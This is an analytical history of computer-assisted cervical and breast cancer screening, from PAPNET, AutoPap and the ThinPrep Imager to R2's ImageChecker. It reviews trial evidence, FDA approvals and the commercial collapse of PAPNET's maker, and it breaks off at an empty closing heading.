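In January 1997, the NHS began sponsoring a trial of PAPNET as first reader at several centres in south-east England. The PRISMATIC Project Management Team (1999), in *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears*, reported on 21,700 routine smears, each read once in the conventional way and once with PAPNET. In both arms, negative slides got the rapid second look that was standard in Britain. The two methods agreed on 89.8% of the smears that were fit to report.

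The headline results appeared in the *Lancet* on 24 April 1999:

| | With PAPNET | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 83% |
| Specificity | 77% | 42% |
| Mean time to screen and report a smear | 3.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |

Saving 6.5 minutes on each of 4.1 million smears would free about 440,000 hours of work a year. Willis and colleagues thought the exact saving could be disputed but had no doubt that it was large.

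The specificity figures cannot be the share of healthy women cleared by screening. A figure of 42% for conventional screening would mean that British laboratories called most normal smears abnormal, but they reported about 82% of all smears as negative.

The specificity figures are low because of how the trial team chose smears for independent review. It sent reviewers 2,906 smears that had been called abnormal and only 298 of the many thousands called negative, then calculated specificity from the reviewed smears. Most of the healthy women's smears in that set were there because they had been wrongly called abnormal.

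Willis and colleagues recalculated the results over the whole trial, using the 298 negatives to estimate what both methods had missed. Counting borderline smears as abnormal, they put specificity at 98.6% with PAPNET and 96.5% without. Those percentages imply about 230 false alarms with PAPNET and 590 without, and the same counts reproduce the published figures if the review set held about 1,010 normal smears:

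| | With PAPNET | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 230 | about 590 |
| Share of the 1,010 or so normal smears under review | 23% | 58% |
| Share of the 16,700 or so normal smears in the trial | 1.4% | 3.5% |

PAPNET's advantage therefore shrinks from 35 percentage points to about two, but it was still worth having. PAPNET cut false alarms by about 60%, and the same cut across England and Wales would spare roughly 75,000 women a year an unnecessary repeat smear or referral.

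At every threshold Willis and colleagues tried, the two methods' sensitivities were within two percentage points of each other. Their absolute sensitivity is much less certain. Reviewers found three abnormal smears among the 298 negatives they checked. At that rate of 1%, the methods would have missed about 160 abnormalities among the roughly 16,000 negative smears that nobody reviewed. The sample was so small that the true number could be anywhere from a few dozen to more than 400. Willis and colleagues estimated that they would have needed to review more than 1,000 negatives for a precise figure. Both methods missed these smears, so the uncertainty does not favour either.

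More seriously, the published report does not make clear whether the people reading with PAPNET knew the conventional result. Willis and colleagues thought they probably did not. If they did, the similar sensitivities would mean little, because each reading could have influenced the other.

### Costa Rica, Utrecht and Australia

Two earlier studies that Willis and colleagues reviewed had used PAPNET as first reader, with different results. In Costa Rica, Sherman and colleagues compared local screening of 7,323 smears with a senior American screener's reading of PAPNET images. Of the 114 women with a high-grade lesion or cancer, the PAPNET reader graded 56 as high-grade and the local laboratory graded 77. When any abnormality counted, including ASCUS, the PAPNET reader detected 98 of the women and the laboratory 91. The PAPNET reader had put many of these women in a milder category, for which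 the usual response was a repeat smear instead of a biopsy. The study also partly compared an American laboratory with a Costa Rican one, and the pathologist who oversaw the PAPNET readings seems to have made the final decision on the correct diagnosis.

The Dutch study, by Doornewaard and colleagues in Utrecht, avoided both problems. The same four screeners read 6,063 old smears with PAPNET and by microscope, and the study checked their readings against seven years of later biopsies and smears. Of 325 women who proved to have severe precancer or cancer, PAPNET screening flagged about 200 and microscope screening about 206, at almost identical specificity. Each method missed more than a third. Some of the missed lesions had probably developed after the smear, and in other cases the smear had probably not collected any abnormal cells.

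The most careful comparison was an Australian study, *A randomized crossover trial of PAPNET for primary cervical screening* (Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues, 2004), in which 21,747 smears were read both manually and with PAPNET. Its investigators included Annabelle Farnsworth, who had led the Sydney rescreening study. *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* (French, 2004), a summary for family doctors, reports that twenty cytologists did the manual reading and that the order of the two methods was randomized for each smear.

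The design rests on a piece of arithmetic that makes such trials affordable. When both methods call a smear abnormal, or both call it normal, that smear adds the same amount to each method's score. The difference between them comes entirely from the smears on which they disagree:

extra lesions found by PAPNET = (lesions only PAPNET flagged) − (lesions only the manual reader flagged)

The same subtraction works for false alarms, so Irwig and colleagues needed an expert verdict on only 372 smears, fewer than 2% of the total. Two cytopathologists who did not know the earlier results reviewed these smears. This design cannot give either method's true sensitivity, because it does not reveal lesions that both methods missed.

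PAPNET found four more true lesions than manual reading and raised two more false alarms. Its sensitivity was 1.3 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 5.8 points lower to 8.4 points higher. If four lesions are 1.3% of the total, the comparison included about 310, so PAPNET might have missed 18 more than the manual readers or found 26 more. Even with more than 20,000 women, that is a wide margin for a test meant to show that PAPNET misses no more lesions than manual reading. The one clear gain was a small drop in smears called unsatisfactory, from 2.13% with manual readers to 1.86% with PAPNET readers, which spares about one woman in 400 a repeat test. French concluded that the choice should depend on cost.

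The Australian trial did not repeat PRISMATIC's gain in specificity. When a reading of mild abnormality or worse counts as positive and moderate abnormality or worse counts as disease, PRISMATIC found PAPNET 0.8 points more specific than conventional reading. The Australian interval rules out an advantage larger than about 0.12 points. PRISMATIC's conventional readers may have been unusually quick to call smears abnormal, as Willis and colleagues describe British screeners doing under pressure. That would have left more false alarms for PAPNET to remove.

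These studies suggest that PAPNET, used as first reader, was about as accurate as a person with a microscope, and much faster in the one trial that measured speed clearly. Two findings by Willis and colleagues are reasons for caution even about that. They found six studies of how consistently people read PAPNET images, and in some of them agreement was poor. They also located 13 unpublished British studies of the accuracy of automated screening, so the published ones may not be a fair sample.

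### A test for the virus

All of these trials tested whether PAPNET could read a smear as well as a person. A Dutch group asked whether reading smears was the best way to find women at risk. Cervical cancer develops from a lasting infection with certain high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV). A laboratory can detect the virus's DNA in the cells left on the sampling brush, even when those cells look normal.

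Rozendaal (2000), in *PCR Based High Risk HPV Testing Is Superior to Neural Network Based Screening*, followed 2,250 Dutch women whose smears between 1988 and 1991 had been normal or borderline. Over an average of 6.4 years, 13 of them developed CIN III, the most advanced stage before cancer. The laboratory had tested all the women for 14 high-risk HPV types. It also used PAPNET to screen the original smears of those 13 women and of 640 who did not develop CIN III, mixing in 31 abnormal slides from elsewhere to keep the readers alert.

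The HPV test had been positive in 12 of the 13 women (92%). PAPNET picked out six (46%), while the original screening had marked three as borderline. Specificity was 95% for the HPV test and 96% for PAPNET. Of the 2,129 women without the virus at the start, only one developed CIN III, and she caught the infection about two years later.

Thirteen cases is a small number, and the study's design put PAPNET at a disadvantage. It included only women whose smears a person had already passed as normal or nearly normal, which excluded the lesions that are easy to find. Some of the 13 women may have had no abnormal cells on their slides. But a rescreening service claims to protect women like these, and PAPNET missed seven of them.

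Much larger trials later confirmed the finding. The review *HPV-Based Screening, Triage, Treatment, and Followup Strategies* reports that in a big randomised trial in the Netherlands, women who had both an HPV test and a smear had fewer advanced precancers and cancers at their next screen five years later than women who had only a smear. Germany now offers both tests together to women of 35 and over, according to *Analysis of the cervical microbiome in women* (2023).

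### From $400 million to $12 million

Neuromedical Systems went public in December 1995 and raised more than $90 million, above the $75.1 million it had expected. *Demise of a Wall Street Star*, an article in the trade magazine *In Vivo*, calls the offering the most successful public offering by a diagnostics company that year and puts Neuromedical's value at $400 million.

PAPNET's maker had revenue of $2.5 million and a net loss of $29.4 million in 1995, according to In Vivo's *Smear Campaign*, published in June 1996. At $18 a slide, covering that year's operating expenses of $31.7 million would have taken about 1.8 million slides, or one in every 28 Pap smears in the United States. That target was conceivable, but only if insurers or a great many women paid.

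Neuromedical Systems promoted PAPNET to women through advertising and a campaign aimed at 30,000 gynaecologists and other doctors. In February 1996 the College of American Pathologists, whose members ran the laboratories that the company needed as customers, complained to the FDA. It said the company was exaggerating the Pap smear's failures to frighten women into asking for PAPNET, and might put some of them off having smears at all.

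Neuromedical Systems and NeoPath, the maker of AutoPap, also accused each other of misleading customers and investors. Neuromedical Systems sued in July 1996, alleging that AutoPap used its technology, and NeoPath responded with its own patent suit in March 1997, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems v. NeoPath*.

A falling share price then forced Neuromedical Systems to adopt a new sales plan for 1998. The Dark Report's *Neuromedical's PAPNET Undergoing Enhancement*, written for laboratory managers, describes the company looking for overseas markets and seeking American approval for primary screening. Neuromedical never got that approval, but NeoPath did in 1998. Around that time, In Vivo's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* called Neuromedical's prognosis "poor".

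On 25 March 1999 the company agreed to sell its technology to AutoCyte, another competitor. AutoCyte and Neuromedical Systems' *Asset Purchase Agreement* (1999) records that the seller intended to file for bankruptcy "to protect against continuing losses". AutoCyte was to pay $4 million in cash and 1.4 million of its own shares for the patents, software, trademarks and FDA approvals. In Vivo put the price at about $12 million, or 3% of the company's earlier value, and reported that NeoPath would pay roughly half and share ownership. The sale included the lawsuit against NeoPath.

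PRISMATIC appeared a month later. On 1 May, *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* (Kmietowicz, 1999) reported in the *British Medical Journal* that PAPNET could be in use in Britain by the end of the year. Its maker was already bankrupt. AutoCyte and NeoPath merged their businesses. PAPNET's FDA approval lasted another decade and belonged to BD Diagnostics when it was withdrawn on 4 June 2009, according to the FDA's record of the device.

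### Why it failed

Price is the simplest explanation, and *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) puts it first, together with the awkwardness of sending slides away. Price also explains the difficulty in primary screening. In the community hospital that Brotzman and colleagues studied, a second cytotechnologist would have cost about $2.10 a slide. If PAPNET saved 60% of a reading, it saved about $1.30, and the company charged $18. Neuromedical Systems could have charged less for primary screening, but it would have had to cut the fee by more than nine tenths for American laboratories to break even on labour alone. Britain was a better prospect, because a health service that cannot hire enough screeners may pay more to save an hour of their time than it pays them in wages for that hour.

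Lack of insurance payment matters less as a separate cause of PAPNET's failure than it first appears, because insurers had reasons to treat PAPNET differently from other new Pap technologies. By 1998 Cytyc was getting insurers to pay for its liquid-based ThinPrep slides. A ThinPrep kit cost laboratories $8 to $10, about half the price of a PAPNET review. The FDA had also approved ThinPrep as a replacement for the ordinary smear, while PAPNET added to the work laboratories already did. The evidence for PAPNET from rescreening was weak as well.

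That evidence probably worsened the company's trouble rather than causing it. By the time the armed forces study came out in 1998, the share price had already fallen far enough to force a change of plan. Laboratory directors had raised the same doubts in 1996, before there was a large independent study to cite. One of them, William Tench of Palomar Pomerado Health System in California, had worked with PAPNET and owned shares in both companies. His laboratory chose AutoPap because the system could recheck all the laboratory's negative slides at half the cost.

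Liquid-based slides also hurt PAPNET. It read conventional smears and, as French notes, could not read ThinPrep slides, so every laboratory that switched to ThinPrep stopped being a possible customer. HPV testing came too late to explain the bankruptcy, since Rozendaal's comparison appeared in August 2000, but it helps explain why nobody had much reason to bring PAPNET back.

The company's choice of market may have mattered as much as any competitor. Tench told In Vivo in 1996 that nobody had invested in these machines so that they could "wind up as quality control devices", and that demand would explode for one that could do the first reading. Neuromedical Systems first sought FDA approval for quality control, which was easier to get, but in that role PAPNET could only add cost. The company ran out of money while seeking approval for first reading, which could have saved money.

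When Willis and colleagues finished their assessment in April 2002, they judged that research had probably made the general case for automated screening, but only barely. Most of that research was on PAPNET, which was no longer sold, and they found no adequate study of the only machine still on the market.

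## AutoPap and later machines that sort or pre-mark Pap slides

AutoPap, PAPNET's main rival, scored whole slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells, without showing the reader individual cells. A person then read the slides it picked out. Laboratories already had to recheck a tenth of their negative slides, and AutoPap offered a better way to choose that tenth. Its maker, NeoPath of Redmond, Washington, later won approval for a use in which nobody read the lowest-scoring slides.

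### Choosing which slides to read again

AutoPap's video microscopes, installed in the laboratory, mapped each specimen at low power and sent images of every field to computers, as CancerNetwork describes. The software analyzed hundreds of features of each cell, including size, shape, density and texture, according to FDA Consumer, and picked out the 10% to 20% of negative slides most likely to be abnormal. A cytotechnologist then searched those slides again under the microscope, with no indication of where to look.

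The FDA approved this use on 29 September 1995, six weeks before it approved PAPNET. The FDA's notice, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), limits the machine to slides that a person has already called normal. The Gray Sheet reported that within about a month NeoPath had signed up two national laboratory companies, SmithKline Beecham and Corning, whose 25 laboratories served 44 states.

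FDA Consumer describes a study of more than 4,000 slides that cytotechnologists had called normal. Rescreening the 10% that AutoPap scored highest found up to half of the missed abnormal slides, compared with about one in ten when a random 10% were rescreened. In the CDC's example of a laboratory with 980 negative slides, including five misses, rescreening 98 slides would find 0.5 misses on average if they were picked at random and up to 2.5 if AutoPap picked them. As many as one in 39 of the AutoPap slides would be a missed abnormality, against one in 196 of the random slides, so the cytotechnologist had more reason to look carefully.

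AutoPap and PAPNET failed in different ways. PAPNET covered every negative slide sent to it, but a person had to recognise an abnormal cell among 128 pictures. With AutoPap, a person saw the whole of each reopened slide, but at least half of the missed abnormal slides were among the 90% that nobody reopened.

### Slides that nobody reads

In June 1996 NeoPath asked the FDA to approve AutoPap for the first reading of Pap slides. An advisory panel recommended against it that September and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet. NeoPath returned in August 1997 with data from about 31,500 slides. On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. The FDA approved it on 5 May.

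beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record, sets out the terms. AutoPap scanned the slides first and could mark up to 25% of them as needing no further review, which let the laboratory file them as negative without anyone looking. Cytotechnologists read the rest in full, and AutoPap also chose at least 15% of all slides for a second human reading. The approval excluded slides that the laboratory had classed as high-risk, for instance because of an earlier abnormal result.

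Letting AutoPap clear low-scoring slides without human review went further than using PAPNET as first reader, since a person still saw 128 images from every PAPNET slide. If AutoPap scored an abnormal slide too low, the mistake would probably go unnoticed until the woman's next smear.

In the approval study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap reduced both missed abnormalities and false alarms compared with standard practice at the time, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. CancerNetwork reports a 33% gain in abnormal findings. Removing slides from human review could not have revealed more abnormalities, so the extra findings must have come from the slides that people did read. AutoPap had ranked these by risk and sent some for a second look.

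NeoPath and AutoCyte, which had jointly bought PAPNET's technology when its maker went bankrupt, merged to form TriPath Imaging. TriPath dropped the rescreening machine and kept the primary screener, which became FocalPoint, according to *MAVARIC*, the report of a British trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011). In October 2006, Becton Dickinson (BD), a large medical supplier, was about to buy TriPath. In 2016, the FDA approved a BD factory in Maryland for a device still listed under the old name, AutoPap (beudamed, *P950009 S020*).

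### Leading the reader to 22 fields

The ThinPrep Imaging System came from Cytyc, which made ThinPrep slides and later became part of Hologic. The FDA approved it on 6 June 2003. The Imager did not rank slides. It chose places on each one:

1. The laboratory stains the slide with Cytyc's own stain, which shows how much DNA each nucleus holds.
2. The machine scans the slide and stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view, out of about 120 that make up the specimen.
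3. A microscope with a motorised stage moves the cytotechnologist from one stored field to the next.
4. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative. If any field looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist must review the whole slide.

Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary, describes the small experiment behind the choice of 22 fields. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides by hand and then again with 15, 20 and 25 machine-chosen fields. The first missed three of 18 abnormal slides by hand, four with 15 fields, two with 20 and five with 25. The second missed none by hand, three with 15 fields, one with 20 and two with 25. Cytyc settled on 20 fields and added two to catch clusters of cells. But the set of 25 presumably included the same 20, so the extra misses with 25 must reflect variation in how people read the same slide. With so few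 abnormal slides, that variation could easily hide the difference between a good number of fields and a bad one.

The main trial ran at four American sites. The same cytotechnologist read each slide by hand and, at least 48 days later, with the Imager. Three independent pathologists then judged every slide on which the readings differed, every slide that both readings called abnormal, and 5% of those that both called negative. The machine could not read 732 slides, or 7%, mostly because of air bubbles. On the remaining 9,550, Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* gives these sensitivities:

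| Slides counted as diseased | By hand | With Imager | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCUS or worse | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| High-grade lesion or worse | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Sensitivity clearly improved only for ASCUS, the least serious category of abnormality. The gain for high-grade abnormalities was about eight slides out of 139. For ASCUS or worse, the change in sensitivity ranged across sites from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 14.4. Each site supplied only two cytotechnologists, so a few people's habits could account for much of that range. The panel judged slides, not biopsies, so the trial could not show whether the extra abnormal slides came from women with precancer.

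Average reading rates rose at every site, from 68–80 slides per eight-hour day to 109–204, and the FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day, twice the limit for reading by hand. But those rates are extrapolations, and most of the cytotechnologists used the Imager for much less than eight hours a day. At the fastest site, where the rate was 204, they averaged 4.5 hours a day. At the only site where they used it for nearly full days, averaging 7.8 hours, the rate was 109. The trial therefore gives little evidence about how well a tired person reads slides near the 200-slide limit.

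### What laboratories said in 2006

By 2006 laboratories had used both machines long enough to form opinions of them. Titus (2006) interviewed several laboratory directors for *How Pap test automation is playing out*, an article in *CAP Today*, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists.

Gene Pawlick ran a large laboratory in California for Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer with its own hospitals. His staff used FocalPoint on conventional smears and filed about 20% of them unread, which he called "a godsend" given the shortage of cytotechnologists. In the laboratory's original study, the machine helped find 53 additional high-grade lesions in a year. David Wilbur of Massachusetts General Hospital also let FocalPoint clear a fifth of his cases, and he pointed out that unread slides can't lead to false alarms. Wilbur was the first author of a 1998 report on AutoPap as a primary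 screener, so he was not a neutral judge of FocalPoint, its successor.

The Imager did not always speed up screening as much as expected. Richard Lozano's laboratory in Kentucky reported 48% more low-grade and 36% more high-grade findings over six months, but to his surprise it did not read many more slides. Wilbur's laboratory rescreened so many slides from high-risk patients by hand that it lost much of the time the Imager saved.

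Most users told Titus that accuracy had improved only slightly, and they distrusted reports of large gains. A laboratory that suddenly finds far more high-grade lesions has probably been missing them for years. Marshall Austin of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had heard of dramatic increases in detection at laboratories that had pushed their staff to read quickly, and said those laboratories had become reluctant to discuss them. Wilbur wanted a big commercial laboratory to publish results from a million slides, but expected lawyers to then demand the names of the women whose results had been wrong.

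Some published studies did report large gains. Lozano later compared 39,717 slides read with the Imager and 87,262 that his staff had read by hand. High-grade findings rose by 38% with the Imager, and biopsy confirmed 83% of them, against 84% before, so the extra findings were probably real. But like several other studies that Kitchener and colleagues list, it compared slides from different women, so a change in the patients or in the readers' caution could also have affected the results.

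### The MAVARIC trial

The British MAVARIC trial (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology) avoided that problem by having people read the same slides both ways. Between March 2006 and February 2009 it collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester, nearly all of them at routine screening, and one large laboratory read the slides. Kitchener and colleagues randomly assigned a third of the slides to manual reading alone and two thirds to both manual and machine-assisted reading. About half the slides went with the ThinPrep Imager and half with a version of FocalPoint that ranked slides and also led the reader to ten fields.

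Manual readers did not know which slides would get a second reading with the machine, and the worse of the two results decided the woman's care. Women with high-grade slides went for colposcopy, as did women with milder abnormalities who tested positive for HPV. The trial counted high-grade lesions and cancers found in tissue, which the Imager's approval trial had not done.

Among the slides with both readings, 707 came from women with such a lesion:

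| | Machine-assisted reading positive | Machine-assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual reading positive** | 577 | 83 |
| **Manual reading negative** | 31 | 16 |

Relative sensitivity is the number of lesions that one method found divided by the number that the other found:

relative sensitivity = (577 + 31) / (577 + 83) = 608 / 660 = 0.92

The confidence interval for relative sensitivity was 0.89 to 0.95. Of the 114 lesions that only one method found, manual reading found 83 and machine-assisted reading found 31, a split that would be very unlikely if the two were equally sensitive. Assuming that manual reading finds 79% of lesions, machine-assisted reading found 6.3 percentage points fewer, more than the 5-point loss that Kitchener and colleagues had set in advance as the largest acceptable. The loss was about the same with both systems.

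Machine-assisted readers also raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against 96.8%. They called 4.2% of slides mildly abnormal, while manual readers called 5.5%. Part of the result may therefore reflect a difference in caution. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that the manual readers' extra caution led to 250 more colposcopies, which found 47 more high-grade lesions. They judged this yield of about one in five worthwhile because the health service already accepted a similar yield for women with mild abnormalities and HPV.

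A review panel then re-examined 61 of the slides on which the machine-assisted reader had missed a lesion that the manual reader caught. On 46 of them, the machine had shown the reader fields containing abnormal cells. Hindsight probably helped the panel see those cells, but an Australian study had a similar result, with abnormal cells in the displayed fields in 31 of 37 misses.

Some of the missed cells lay at the edge of a field of view. A person moving a slide by hand overlaps the fields, so a cell at the edge of one appears nearer the middle of the next, but the motorised microscope jumped between separate fields. The misses occurred evenly over the three years, so inexperience does not explain them. Screeners also found the work more monotonous than ordinary reading and preferred the old method.

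Screeners read 19 or 20 slides an hour with the machines, compared with eight or nine by hand. Their output over a whole working day rose by only 60% to 80%, because they also did rapid checks of negative slides, which the machines did not speed up. The cost of finding one high-grade lesion was almost the same, at £2,892 with the machines and £2,838 without, according to the trial's executive summary. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify introducing machine-assisted reading.

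The trial was more favourable to FocalPoint's ranking, the descendant of AutoPap's original score. The highest-risk fifth of the slides that needed reading held almost two thirds of the high-grade lesions:

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | Women with a high-grade lesion or cancer | Per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 2 |
| Lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 3,474 | 18 | 5 |
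| Fourth | 3,303 | 18 | 5 |
| Third | 3,270 | 29 | 9 |
| Second | 3,238 | 41 | 13 |
| Highest-risk fifth | 3,028 | 205 | 68 |

The laboratory could have left 22% of slides unread and missed 3% of these lesions. Among routine screening samples, it would have missed two of 222, or under 1%. One of the ten women with lesions in the unread group had an early invasive cancer, which was not caught by the quick human check that British laboratories gave every negative slide. Kitchener and colleagues thought the ranking was reliable enough to study further as a way to save staff time. In this laboratory, a machine that cleared the easiest slides without human review did less harm than one that helped people read all the slides.

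A larger Scottish evaluation favoured the machines. It randomly assigned about 110,000 samples in six laboratories to reading by hand or with the ThinPrep Imager. The share reported as high-grade was 1.38% by hand and 1.45% with the Imager, and the evaluation concluded that the Imager was safe and more efficient. But each slide was read in only one of the two ways, and the evaluation counted abnormal reports without checking them against tissue. MAVARIC is better evidence about lesions, though it comes from one laboratory, and the Scottish results are a reason to doubt that the loss would be 8% everywhere.

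### Testing for the virus first

HPV testing has since removed much of the reading that these machines were meant to speed up. England completed its switch to testing for the virus first in 2019, and its laboratories now read slides only from women who test positive. In the Manchester figures, about 15% of women with normal slides carried high-risk HPV, as did about 63% of those tested after a mild abnormality. If nearly all women with high-grade slides carried it too, a laboratory that tested for HPV first would read roughly one slide in five. At that rate, England would have read about 700,000 slides for the 3.6 million women it screened in 2008–9. High-grade lesions would also be about five times as common on the slides that were read, at 8% instead of 1.5%, so screeners would no longer spend nearly all their time on normal slides.

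Fewer slides also make a machine harder to pay for. MAVARIC's cost estimates assumed machines running at full capacity, which already required more slides than English laboratories had. At William Tench's laboratory in California, an early buyer of AutoPap, volume had fallen from more than 35,000 slides a year to 6,000 or 7,000 by 2006, after changes in insurance contracts. Tench told Titus that he could barely justify the maintenance fee.

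American laboratories have kept more of the work of reading Pap slides. The FDA allows doctors to use an HPV test on its own, after a borderline (ASCUS) Pap result, or together with a Pap test, as Innolitics' *cobas HPV Test* records for one product. Laboratories still have a slide to read for each woman who has both tests. Hologic has continued to develop its machine for this market. Its *FDA Approval of ThinPrep Integrated Imager Expands Automated Imaging for Pap Testing* (2018) announced a smaller model that scans a slide in about 90 seconds and then shows 22 fields, as the earlier model did.

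Deep learning reached routine Pap reading in the United States only in 2024, when the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System. It photographs the whole slide, and a deep network picks out suspicious cells and shows them to the cytologist as a gallery on a screen. PAPNET did nearly the same in 1995, but its network was far less capable and slides had to be posted to New York. With Genius, the cytologist can also view the rest of the slide on screen, and a person still makes the diagnosis.

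In England, HPV vaccination is reducing the number of lesions for screening to find. Girls aged 12 and 13 began receiving the vaccine in September 2008, and the first of them reached 25, when women are invited for regular screening, in about 2020.

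## ImageChecker and its approval for mammography

R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, brought the computer second reader to mammography. Its ImageChecker, which the FDA approved in June 1998, directed radiologists back to places they might have overlooked on the films. PAPNET's maker charged for every slide it scanned, but R2 sold clinics the machine itself, at a list price of $179,500.

### From Chicago to Los Altos

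The software came largely from the University of Chicago, where Kunio Doi, a professor of radiology, and his colleagues had spent about a decade writing programs to find signs of cancer on mammograms. R2 started in 1993 to market that work, according to *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) in the radiology trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) reports that R2 also used algorithms from Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre.

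Robert Schmidt, one of the Chicago group, argued for such programs at a public workshop that the FDA (1996) held in January 1996 on how it should evaluate them. He estimated that radiologists missed 30% of the breast cancers present at screening. A second radiologist could find up to 15% more cancers, but only about 5% of American practices used one. The Chicago group had been running its program in its own clinic for more than a year, and the program marked 86% of the cancers found by screening among the first 1,149 patients.

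The Chicago program did less well at finding cancers that the first reader had missed, which is what a second reader has to do. Schmidt estimated that it found about half of them. Doi's group later ran a prototype on the mammograms of 12,670 women, 79 of whom developed breast cancer. Radiologists had missed 23 of those cancers, and the computer marked 12 of the 23, or 52% (Susman, 2000, *CAD systems prove valuable as second readers in mammography*). With only 23 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 73%.

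Some of the sharpest advice at the FDA workshop came from people who worked on Pap smears. David Zahniser of Cytyc, the maker of ThinPrep, argued that a trial needs one group of readers with the computer and another without it, because taking part in any trial makes people more attentive. He also wanted disease to be as rare in the trial as in routine work. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories feared that people using the new devices would grow complacent and detect less disease. Participants complained that developers often tested a program on some of the same cases they had used to train it.

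### Triangles and asterisks

Each examination went through the following steps, by Hardin's account:

1. A technician feeds the films into a laser digitiser, which measures the brightness at points 50 micrometres (a twentieth of a millimetre) apart. Each film becomes an image of about 6,000 by 6,000 pixels with 4,096 possible shades of grey.
2. One part of the program looks for calcifications, the tiny calcium specks. It picks out points brighter than a set threshold. If three or more lie within an area about 2.5 millimetres wide, it treats them as a cluster.
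3. Another part looks for masses. It follows the gradients, meaning how quickly the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, to find the outline of a bright patch. It also looks for spicules, bright lines that radiate from a centre like spokes, because a mass with more spicules is more likely to be cancer.
4. The program weighs the features of each candidate and marks those that score above a cut-off, with a triangle for a calcification cluster and an asterisk for a mass.
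5. The radiologist reads the original films on a motorised light box in the ordinary way. Two monitors above the films then show small copies with the marks on them.
6. The radiologist looks again at the marked places on the original films and decides whether to recall the woman.

The 2.5-millimetre area is only about 50 pixels across in an image of 36 million pixels, so a person can easily miss a faint cluster. A program that checks every pixel has an advantage. Masses are harder to find because they vary so much in shape. A fixed template would not work, so R2 used a neural network. *Expanding Horizons*, a later review of artificial intelligence in breast imaging, reports that the training set contained only several hundred cancers and normal mammograms.

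A later version of the software marked calcifications more reliably than masses. On a large set of known cancers, it marked 399 of 406 calcifications (98%) and 580 of 677 masses (86%), according to CancerNetwork's *CAD Accurate in Digital Images*. On normal cases it made an average of 0.5 false marks per image, or two per woman, with four films each. Among 1,000 screened women, five of them with cancer, a radiologist would see about 2,000 false marks and perhaps ten true ones, if the software marked each cancer on both views of the breast.

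Within any one version of the software, R2 could reduce the false marks only by raising the cut-off and losing some cancers. By 2008 the company belonged to Hologic, and Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for a digital version, gave clinics a choice of three settings:

| Setting | Calcifications marked | Masses marked | False marks per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest false marks | 95% | 83% | 1.0 |
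| Intermediate | 96% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Most cancers marked | 97% | 90% | 2.0 |

Moving from the strictest setting to the most sensitive one adds one false mark per woman. Even if all five cancers in every 1,000 women were masses, the most sensitive setting would mark only one more cancer for about every 2,900 women. For each extra cancer marked, the radiologist would have to dismiss about 2,900 more false marks, and might have found the cancer unaided.

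The FDA allowed radiologists to use the marks only after they had finished their own reading. This was meant to keep the first search complete, since a radiologist who saw the marks first might look only there. Hologic told users not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had left it unmarked. It also listed the software's limitations, including that it did not compare films with earlier ones and was less sensitive to masses more than 2.5 centimetres across.

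Hologic compared ImageChecker to a spellchecker. The comparison is apt in one respect, because ImageChecker pointed to a place without indicating whether it was cancer. Doi told Hardin that a program that classified lesions as malignant or benign would enter "a delicate domain of physicians", and he was unsure how the FDA would treat one.

### The 1998 approval

R2 began selling ImageChecker in Europe early in 1997, more than a year before it could sell the device in the United States. European rules let the manufacturer certify the device itself, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 Technology begins European sales of computer-aided mammography device*. In the United States, R2 chose premarket approval over a less rigorous application. Its chairman expected the FDA to hold rival companies to the same standard and so keep some of them out of the market.

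The FDA received the application for ImageChecker on 16 December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The review took less than half as long as PAPNET's. The advisory panel had endorsed the system unanimously. At its meeting, FDA medical officer William Sacks said that ImageChecker could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists would otherwise identify, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

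The FDA (1998) was more modest in its public announcement, saying that ImageChecker improved radiologists' detection from about 80 out of 100 cancers to almost 88. It based the approval on the manufacturer's clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and on the panel's recommendation. It also explained why the gain could not be larger. Radiologists missed an estimated 20 cancers for every 80 that screening found. They had overlooked about half of these, while the other half had looked benign.

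The announcement's increase from 80 cancers found in 100 without the computer to 88 with it was more likely a projection than an observed result, although the wording suggests that radiologists had actually found them. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000), the main published account of R2's evidence, shows how such a projection works.

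### Looking back at earlier films

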